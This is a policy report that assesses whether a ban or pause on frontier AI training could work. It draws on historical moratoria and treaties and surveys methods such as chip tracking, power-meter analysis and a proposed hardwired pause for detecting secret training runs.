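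Several AI companies in at least two countries are near the frontier, so this premise holds for AI. But they are less independent than Newton and Leibniz were. They read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and, if Anthropic's accusation against actors linked to Alibaba is right, train on one another's outputs, so some of the followers would slow down if the leaders stopped. Frontier training also costs so much that few companies can do it, and a government can regulate a few known companies more easily than many unknown inventors.

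Published methods and open weights are a serious problem for a ban on existing AI. But a ban on stronger models would apply to weights that don't exist yet, and companies keep some of the necessary methods secret. This is Joy's reason for acting early, and it gets weaker with every model released openly.

Falling costs would eventually let someone like Drexler's basement hacker build dangerous AI. For now, frontier training is closer to his description of nuclear weapons, because it needs scarce equipment and large sites. That will last only as long as dangerous capability requires so much compute. AI companies' own work causes part of the fall in costs, so a ban that drew people and money away from the field would also slow that fall.

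Whether one defector could defeat a ban depends on what the ban is for. One could be enough if a single uncontrolled system could destroy civilisation or give its owner a permanent lead. Even then, fewer builders would mean fewer chances of disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. If nine stopped and the tenth was no more reckless than before, the chance would be 5%.

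### The iron law of prohibition

A ban may also change what people make. In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner against drug laws, coined the phrase "iron law of prohibition" for the tendency of stricter enforcement to produce stronger drugs. Smugglers have to hide their shipments, so they want to fit as much value as possible into a small space. Under American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, the trade shifted from beer towards spirits, and some researchers explain why fentanyl replaced heroin in the same way.

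The iron law of prohibition concerns the form of the banned goods and doesn't imply that people consume as much after a ban as before. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that Americans' alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60 to 70% of that level over the next several years.

For AI, the equivalent of a stronger drink is more capability from fewer visible chips. If governments limited training compute, the iron law predicts that developers would put more effort into efficient methods, split training among many small sites, and distil or modify existing models. They might also use more compute for inference, which a limit on training wouldn't cover. Reported training runs should then bunch just below the limit, and efficiency should improve faster than before, which would make forbidden models easier to build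 in secret.

The comparison with drugs is loose. Distillers already knew how to make spirits, whereas researchers would have to invent compact frontier models. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to cut the cost of training, so a ban might add little pressure to do so. Hidden AI is also harder to sell than illegal liquor, because a bootlegger could supply customers a bottle at a time, while a company that offered a banned model to the public would reveal itself. The groups most likely to build hidden models are therefore those that want them for their own use, such as armed forces or companies that use AI to do research.

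### Technologies that people chose not to build

Grace disputes the idea that a valuable technology is irresistible. She argues that people slow or abandon valuable things all the time out of caution or ethical concern, citing examples from vaccine trials to human cloning. Some of this restraint needed no treaty. Countries with different cultures have held back from genetically altering humans, although she thinks doing so would make them more competitive. People may avoid an activity because they expect it to hurt them or because others would shun them for it, and countries with similar interests may pass similar laws without negotiating. If advanced AI endangers the people who build it, she suggests, spreading good information could achieve much of what a ban would.

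This is a good reply to the claim that economic forces always win, but a weaker reply to the military version of the argument. A country that forgoes advanced AI might well fear defeat by a rival that has it, a fear that doesn't arise with human cloning. Weapons programmes are a closer comparison, and Maas's research includes many of them.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more study. He believes people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the dangerous weapons that states built and pay little attention to the ones they didn't. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, and sometimes they are right. Some of the projects ended because of cost, political infighting or doubts about feasibility, so they are weak evidence of whether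 a ban can hold against people who want the technology and know how to make it. The list also can't give a success rate, because nobody has made a matching count of failed attempts at restraint.

Maas does not think the record makes AI a promising case. He points out that the steps along the way are profitable, that no single institution controls the technology, and that AI lacks many of the features that helped states agree on earlier weapons bans. He concludes only that restraint has worked more often than people expected at the time, so nobody should rule it out for AI without examining the possibility.

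### Stopping for ever and delaying

Much of the dispute comes from confusing "nobody can stop this for ever" with "nobody can delay this". Grace suspects that people often make this mistake about AI, counting any stall that isn't permanent as no time at all. She quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", according to which people will obtain every important capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture would be equally true if superintelligence arrived in 2030 or in 2300. She also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He meant this pessimistically, but he accepted that restraint would cause a delay.

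Critics who argue that a ban wouldn't change the timing must also show that the next developer is close behind and that the ban wouldn't slow it down. This is most plausible when a rule binds only the leader. The delay is then roughly the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. That gap was hours for Bell and Gray, and Scher and colleagues estimate it at about six months for an American pause. If the rule binds the nearest rivals too, the delay lasts until the first capable group outside the rule catches up, probably with less compute and with nobody ahead of it to copy.

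Carlsmith estimates that such a delay is worth having if it lowers the risk by as little as one percentage point a year. Grace thinks huge efforts might gain only a couple of years in the worst case, but she considers that valuable. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can shift quickly, so one year of delay could lead to enough support for another.

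The benefit of a delay disappears if it puts a much more careless developer in the lead. Suppose the present leader has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of safety work lowers every developer's risk by three percentage points. A two-year delay would reduce the leader's risk to 14%. But if the ban let a rival whose risk was ten points higher take the lead, the risk would be 24%, which is worse than with no ban. Drexler objected to local bans for this reason. He feared that they might work, but only in the countries that adopted them, and warned that short of total success, "a major success would mean disaster for the democracies".

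## What happened when other technologies were banned or paused?

Since the 1970s, governments and scientists have tried to halt technologies from gene splicing to nuclear weapons. Some of these bans and pauses lasted decades. One, a treaty, failed before it took legal effect because a government that helped write it had already decided to break it.

### Scientists who paused their own research

Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, took off in 1972 and alarmed some of the people doing it. They feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the danger. The group had no power to enforce this request,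 and many scientists thought the fears were exaggerated. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria and reported that every researcher complied with this one.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, despite some strong objections, to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines the next year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes the good compliance partly to scientists' sense of duty and partly to the fact that the NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw its funding. Most private firms also followed the guidelines,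 because Congress was considering tighter ones.

The worst fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be wrong. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that hundreds of millions of experiments have been done since the Asilomar conference without any documented harm to public health. He thinks the approach worked because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an organised opposition formed, and he doubts that it would work where economic interests are at stake. The pause was also easier to accept because researchers gave up only a few experiments for a few months and expected to resume them, whereas an AI company that paused would fall behind others competing for the same customers.

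Virologists tried something similar in 2012. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, an example of gain-of-function research. That January, 39 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended to about a year. Herzog and Parson think the researchers treated the problem as unfounded public fear and used the time more to explain themselves than to listen. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

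When the US paused funding for some gain-of-function research on viruses, officials expected to need about a year to write new rules. They took more than three, and lifted the pause in December 2017. It had covered only about two dozen experiments, and the NIH exempted ten projects while it was in force. The government asked privately funded laboratories to stop voluntarily, and foreign laboratories without American funding could continue.

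People also disagreed about which research the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover work on bat coronaviruses that EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics have argued ever since that the pause should have stopped this work. A rule against training "dangerous" models would lead to the same kind of dispute over which models it covers.

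### Rules that survived a violation

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The declaration was not binding, although many countries had their own laws or guidelines. China's 2003 guidelines forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty.

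In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. No other births from edited embryos are known.

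This is a fairly good record for a rule that many fertility clinics could have broken with the help of a competent geneticist. But few people wanted to break it. He Jiankui's patients were couples in which the father had HIV, and clinics could already protect the child from the virus more safely by washing the sperm. He also wanted fame, so he publicized what he had done.

Demand for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was much stronger. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, but the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty signed in 1987, ended almost all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest of the world by 2010. National governments enforced it through production limits and import licences. Members also refused to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid for poorer ones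 to convert their factories.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Someone was making it again, and investigators from a campaign group found Chinese foam makers who said they used it because it was cheaper. In 2019 other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their earlier level.

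Cheats got away with breaking the treaty for about six years, even though nearly every country belongs to it and instruments can detect the banned product in the air. The treaty survived because the damage was proportional to the amount released. The extra emissions were about 4% of the late-1980s peak and slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery. Most manufacturers already had good substitutes and no reason to go back to the banned product.

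### The secret Soviet weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

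At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a new, supposedly civilian organisation. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research and production facilities, and some of its plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely.

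Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, examines why the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up its own. Soviet generals believed the United States was ahead of them militarily, and they distrusted the announcement. When Soviet officials visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, the health minister complained that they had seen it only superficially. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Some scientists also wanted military funding because Soviet biology lagged behind the West. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly said the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines.

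Until 1971, American intelligence used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The reports may have influenced the decision, though Leitenberg doubts it.

Western governments began to suspect the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got firm evidence only in 1989, when a scientist who had run one of the main laboratories defected. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in just over a year to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed, by which time it had been violating the convention for 17 years. Talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the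 laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US State Department still voices concern about biological work in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

The Soviet bioweapons programme is the strongest historical evidence that a determined state can cheat on a ban. It also slightly weakens the case that Asilomar succeeded, because the programme aimed to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons, and nobody outside could have known whether its laboratories were observing Berg's pause.

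Yet the United States did not go back to making biological weapons when it learned of the secret Soviet programme. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland beyond Alaska. The programme was dangerous, but it didn't give Moscow a decisive lead. People who fear a secret AI programme think it might give such a lead to whoever runs it.

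### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there could be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, adds that when pressed, Kennedy gave a figure as high as 25. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear powers today, with about 12,187 warheads in total.

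Kennedy's number is a poor baseline, because nobody knows how many states would have built the bomb if no one had tried to stop them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) offers a better one. About 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 16 or 17 launched one, and ten obtained deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, leaving nine nuclear-armed states. On these figures, nearly half of the countries that considered the bomb never started a programme, but about 60% of those that started one succeeded. Restraint mostly worked early, before a programme had scientists, budgets and military support.

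The first and most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds that AI researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from that failure, including that rivals reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead.

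The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred every other member from acquiring them. An Asterisk magazine essay republished by Bunk compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, because inspections were weak and several countries with active nuclear programmes had not joined. India, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons as non-members. North Korea is the only country to have joined and then built the bomb. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

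Other pressures did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies under American protection had less need for a bomb, and American threats in the 1970s helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The necessary uranium or plutonium is also hard to make. Even civil nuclear power has helped, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022). A country with reactors attracts attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and it has more to lose from sanctions. The article suggests that the old fear of reactors spreading the bomb made that outcome less likely, because it led governments to set up these controls.

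Governments have also used force against nuclear programmes, with mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then ran a larger secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran came under attack again from February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the damaged sites since the first strikes. They cannot account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

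The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, said in October that he had seen no sign of rebuilding at those sites. But the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The bombing destroyed equipment, but it also left the inspectors knowing much less than before. Iran is still a member of the treaty, though in November one of its highest religious bodies asked the authorities to study leaving (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026)).

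### Halts that went on and on

No federal law has banned nuclear power in the United States, but construction of new plants stopped almost completely. None of the reactors now operating began construction between 1978 and 2013. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%.

American utilities started cancelling orders for nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as interest rates climbed and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had planned for. They could burn coal and gas instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, also raised costs by adding safety requirements, especially after the accident, and supporters of nuclear power blame it for making new plants too expensive. France went on building reactors through the 1980s, and China is building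 them now, so the American stall did not stop the technology abroad. It may have slowed the technology's development, since most new reactors still use types that engineers had developed by 1970.

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. Half a century later, the country still has no permanent store for the waste from its nuclear power stations.

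Commercial whaling is a similar case. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986 and to reassess the decision by 1990. Its scientific committee reported in 1990 that some whale stocks could support limited hunting. Members kept the moratorium anyway, and the committee's chairman resigned. Norway had formally objected, which the rules allowed, and resumed hunting in 1993. Japan hunted under an exemption for research, then left the commission in 2019. Even so, catches are far below their earlier level.

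In an even odder example described by Herzog and Parson, the US government lifted a pause on funding research with human embryos in 1975, on condition that an ethics board reviewed each proposal. The board's mandate and money ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them. That left no one who could approve funding, so the pause continued in practice.

These cases are relevant to the worry that a pause on AI might never end. Opponents of whaling objected to the killing itself, so no evidence about whale numbers would have satisfied them. Some supporters of an AI pause want time for safety research, while others don't want superintelligence at all, and a coalition of the two could find it just as hard to agree to end the pause.

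### How frontier AI compares

The table sets frontier AI beside the eight main cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Activity | Demand | Visibility | Capable makers | Substitutes | Could one violation undo the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Strong among scientists, little money yet | Low, but scientists publish | A small research field | Other experiments | Only if a harmful organism escaped |
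| Gain-of-function research | Modest | Low, but funders see proposals | A few specialist laboratories | Some safer methods | Yes, if a virus escaped |
| Heritable gene editing | Weak | Low until someone announces a birth | Many clinics | Usually good | No |
| CFCs | Strong at first | High, through air samples | Many factories | Good | No |
| Biological weapons | Weak in Washington, strong in Moscow | Very low | Many states | Nuclear weapons, for some | Unlikely |
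| Nuclear weapons | Strong in some states | Fairly high | Dozens of states | A powerful ally | No, but neighbours may follow |
| US nuclear power plants | Falling from the 1970s | Very high | A few firms | Coal and gas | No |
| Commercial whaling | Fairly weak | High | A few fleets | Good | No |
| Frontier AI training | Very strong and growing | Large sites are visible, their use is not | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Existing models for many uses, none for winning a race | Possibly |

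Substitutes seem to have mattered most. CFCs had thousands of users and many producers, but the ban still worked because substitutes let people keep their refrigerators. A pause on frontier training would have some of this advantage, since customers could keep using existing models. But a company or government that wants to be ahead in AI would have no comparable substitute.

A pause can hold even when violations are hard to detect. Nobody could monitor every genetics laboratory in 1974, but the scientists had reason to comply because they wanted to publish their results and needed grants. Biopreparat's scientists needed neither, because the state paid them to work in secret. An AI company that sells its models openly is closer to Berg's colleagues in this respect, and a military AI programme is closer to Biopreparat.

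AI differs most from the successful cases in how strong the demand is and how much harm a single violation could do. Most of these rules could work despite some violations. A few illegal factories did not destroy the ozone layer, and three gene-edited children did not change the human gene pool. If one uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm, a ban would need far better compliance than the Montreal Protocol achieved.

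Nuclear weapons are probably the closest match to AI. Some states wanted them badly, and making them takes scarce materials and large plants. Restrictions slowed their spread and kept the number of owners down, but this involved sanctions and several military attacks. Unlike nuclear weapons, though, AI brings in money from customers.

### The cases that nobody counts

Eight cases are too few to give a success rate, and these are not a random sample. Spectacular failures are easy to remember. In 1899, for example, the European powers agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the agreement did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. Maas argues that technologies people quietly dropped are easier to miss.

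The record can also make bans look more effective than they were, because some apparent successes of restraint owe little or nothing to a rule. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon designed to scatter radioactive material, although an attempt to ban it by treaty failed. Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States had thousands of nuclear ones.

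Of the eight restrictions, those on CFCs and heritable gene editing stopped nearly all of the activity, and those on nuclear weapons and whaling reduced it. Recombinant DNA research resumed after seven months and gain-of-function research after about three years, both under closer supervision than before. American reactor construction stopped for 35 years, though an unknown share of that was due to economics. The Biological Weapons Convention completely failed to stop the government that most wanted to break it.

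Few of these eight restrictions failed outright, but complete success against strong demand was also rare. The clearest example of such success is the ban on CFCs, which depended on substitutes. None of the restrictions is much more than 50 years old, so they are reasonable evidence about delays of a few years or decades, but very weak evidence about a permanent ban.

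## Could a forbidden training run be detected?

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. The American government would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and would struggle even to list who should certify. Unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few uses, data and computing power are easy to get and have many permitted uses. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor.

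The hardest problem for inspectors is still that computing power has so many permitted uses. But the amount needed to train a frontier model is no longer easy to get.

### What a frontier run needs

Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months at the Stargate data centre in Texas. That is about 290 to 440 million chip-hours. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt each. At that rate, Astra's chips would have drawn 100 MW continuously, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Newer chips draw more power than H100s, so the real figure was probably higher.

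A company might try to hide such a run among its ordinary work. If it could divert 5% of its chips without anyone noticing, it would need two million chips to free up 100,000. That is about a tenth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world total, and nearly twice the 1.12 million attributed to China. With a fleet of 200,000 chips, the company could divert only 10,000, and it would have to keep the same run secret for 40 to 60 months.

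These figures are reassuring only about runs as large as Astra's. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if Astra's chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40% of their rated speed, the run used at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 400 times the limit. At that speed per chip, a thousand H100s could reach the limit in about a month. Inspectors who could easily detect another run as large as Astra's might therefore miss most violations of this treaty.

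Governments could make detection easier by setting the limit higher, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. But according to the LessWrong post *AI breakout time*, each new model helps researchers build the next. A pause that began at a higher level would leave cheats with better AI, so they could advance faster.

### How the supply chain narrows

Factories print the circuits of top AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do it. Each costs about $200 million, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, and the Dutch government requires export permits for them. Fithian and two colleagues write in Mint that a single machine fills containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Inspectors could reasonably hope to know where every machine is.

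ASML in turn depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A country that wanted to copy ASML's machines in secret would have to copy the mirrors too. Some raw materials, such as high-purity quartz, also come from only a few places.

Fabrication is the next narrow point, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Inspectors at its plants could count the chips and track them to their buyers. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use. Inspectors could check their count against these firms' sales, since a factory that hid some of its chips would still have to buy memory for them.

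Finally, the chips go into data centres, which need building permits, cooling equipment and a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new chips in this way, or halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

The control is weaker for less advanced chips. China can build the second-best type of lithography machine, though Fithian says it still needs foreign parts to do so. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has also made fairly advanced chips despite American export controls. Watching the factories also misses the millions of chips that people already own.

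### Counting the chips and finding the hidden ones

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days from its start to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Each country would give an international technical body a register of these chips, listing their type, number and location, and their serial numbers where available. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction.

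The 16-chip rule fits the treaty's limits on training, because 16 H100s at full speed take about a week to do 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. For runs between those levels, developers would have to hand over their code and give supervised access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that it used only methods from an approved list, because a new method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

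A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of those have open weights. The limit might at least prevent anyone from improving them much.

A register lists only the chips that countries admit to having. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into tracking new chips, controlling known ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on compute falls. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI could place only 15% of the stock in particular buildings, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after more tracing. That is ten times what Astra needed,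 but many of those chips may belong to small companies and have nothing to do with a secret project.

Satellites can help find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers, which are unusual beside a building that small. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

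Brookings was roughly right that a thousand chips could be hidden in an ordinary-looking building, and that many chips could break the draft treaty in a month. It was probably wrong that a run like Astra's could be hidden, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government making a serious effort could conceal a site with even 100,000 H100s.

Developers may also be able to avoid large sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that they can now spread a training run across several data centres or countries, so that no single building shows the expected power use. The draft treaty would make this illegal by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to find the cluster, a problem that MIRI, whose staff wrote the treaty, examines in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

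For small or scattered sites, inspectors would rely mostly on human sources and written records. Fithian points out that AI chips are expensive enough to leave long records of manufacture and sale, and that a business that hid them from the tax authorities would lose large deductions. Such records are good evidence against companies, but a government building a secret site would have no tax incentive to disclose its chips.

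Brookings's exception for whistleblowers is a large one, because training a frontier model takes many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to the research, so governments could interview a good share of them and watch for any who disappear from public work. But the Soviet biological weapons programme also employed many scientists, and Western governments had no firm evidence of it until one defected. A training run that needs 100 MW of electricity would be harder to hide than those scientists' laboratories were.

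### Checking what the known chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out whether the chips are training a model or running one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, devices on the network could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure the power they use. The other three sources are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

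Inspectors could combine sensor readings with checks on what the operator says it ran. The operator would declare each job and keep records of it. Inspectors would pick pieces of those jobs at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides guard, and check that the results match. They would then compare the total computation the declared jobs needed with the total implied by the power readings. If the declared total was lower, the chips might have been doing something else.

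The lower the limit, the more precise this accounting must be. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year. Repeating Astra's run there would use at least a third of them, so inspectors could be wrong by 10% and still notice. The thousand-chip run that breaks the draft treaty's limit would use less than 0.1%, which an error of that size could easily hide.

A power meter can also pick up the rhythm of training. About once a second, the chips draw more power to compute, then less while they exchange results. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's supply. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms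 in 1% of cases. At that rate, a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

The researchers then simulated eight ways of disguising the training. Only one defeated the method on five-minute samples, hiding the training in up to 73% of them. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

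Those results are encouraging, but the readings came from a computer model, and the method would also react to other equipment with a similar cycle. Kimpson and colleagues mention two earlier tests with closer access to the chips. In one, a probe clamped around the power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The other used the chips' own readings and was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when researchers disguised them. Inspectors would have months to notice a frontier run, but a disguise that worked at first might keep working throughout.

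Governments could also build a permission check into the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that must verify a signed licence before part of a chip will work. The chip generates a new random number for each licence, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. The design is for future chips and would not help with those already in use.

### The hardwired pause

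Inspectors would have less to check if the chips could not train a frontier model. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause" that would last about ten years. The United States and China would both have to want to pause if each could verify what the other was doing.

Factories would stop making chips capable of frontier training and switch to inference-only chips. These would be fast at the operations needed to run a finished model but restrict some of those needed to train one. Manufacturers could also make the new chips run only approved models. Inspectors would register and monitor the old chips until owners retired them as new ones became available. Some training-capable chips could remain at internationally governed research sites, where scientists would use them openly.

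The plan is attractive because it lets people keep using AI while the means of training new models shrink. Cheating would also get harder over time, because a secret project would need either old chips, which would be disappearing from the market, or a secret factory to make more.

One kind of inference-only chip is already a commercial product. Taalas, a Canadian company, makes a chip with a single model's weights built permanently into its circuits, and the chip designer AMD has agreed to buy the company, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Analysts told Network World that customers would dislike single-model hardware because they would have to replace it when a better model appeared. That objection would matter much less during a pause on new models.

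The existing product falls far short of what the plan needs. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the first Taalas chip holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights. A trillion-weight model would need about 125 such chips at the same density. But the Taalas chip uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so factory inspectors could easily tell it from a training chip. More flexible inference-only chips would be harder to design, because training and inference share much of the same arithmetic and the designers would have to block training without crippling inference.

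The people proposing the plan say in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They warn that American or Chinese leaders may lose patience, and that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips. Chip factories would need strict monitoring. Governments would also have to stop developers of existing frontier models from exploiting what could become a protected monopoly.

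The plan looks weakest in its early years. Until the new chips replaced the old ones, the pause would depend on monitoring training-capable chips, as any other plan would, and Fithian admits that the tools for this are still in development. He thinks the scale of frontier training makes up for their flaws. It may well do so for runs like Astra's, but much less for smaller ones.

### How soon could inspections begin?

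Governments could use some of these measures almost immediately, while others exist only on paper. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Measure | What it does | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and tax records | Trace chips to their owners | In use | Governments can buy in secret |
| Satellite images | Find large data centres | In use | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
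| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Uncover secret work of any size | Long used in other fields | Someone has to talk or make a mistake |
| Resident inspectors | Watch declared sites | Possible with existing methods | They may learn company secrets |
| Power meters | Recognise the rhythm of training | Tested on chips and in simulations | False alarms and disguises |
| Rerunning declared work | Checks the operator's account | Methods in development | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
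| Network taps | Compare data traffic with declared work | No complete system | Hard to install and secure |
| Records kept by the chip | Show what it has done | Basic security features exist | A hostile owner or supplier might tamper |
| Licence-locked chips | Block unapproved use | Design | Don't cover existing chips |
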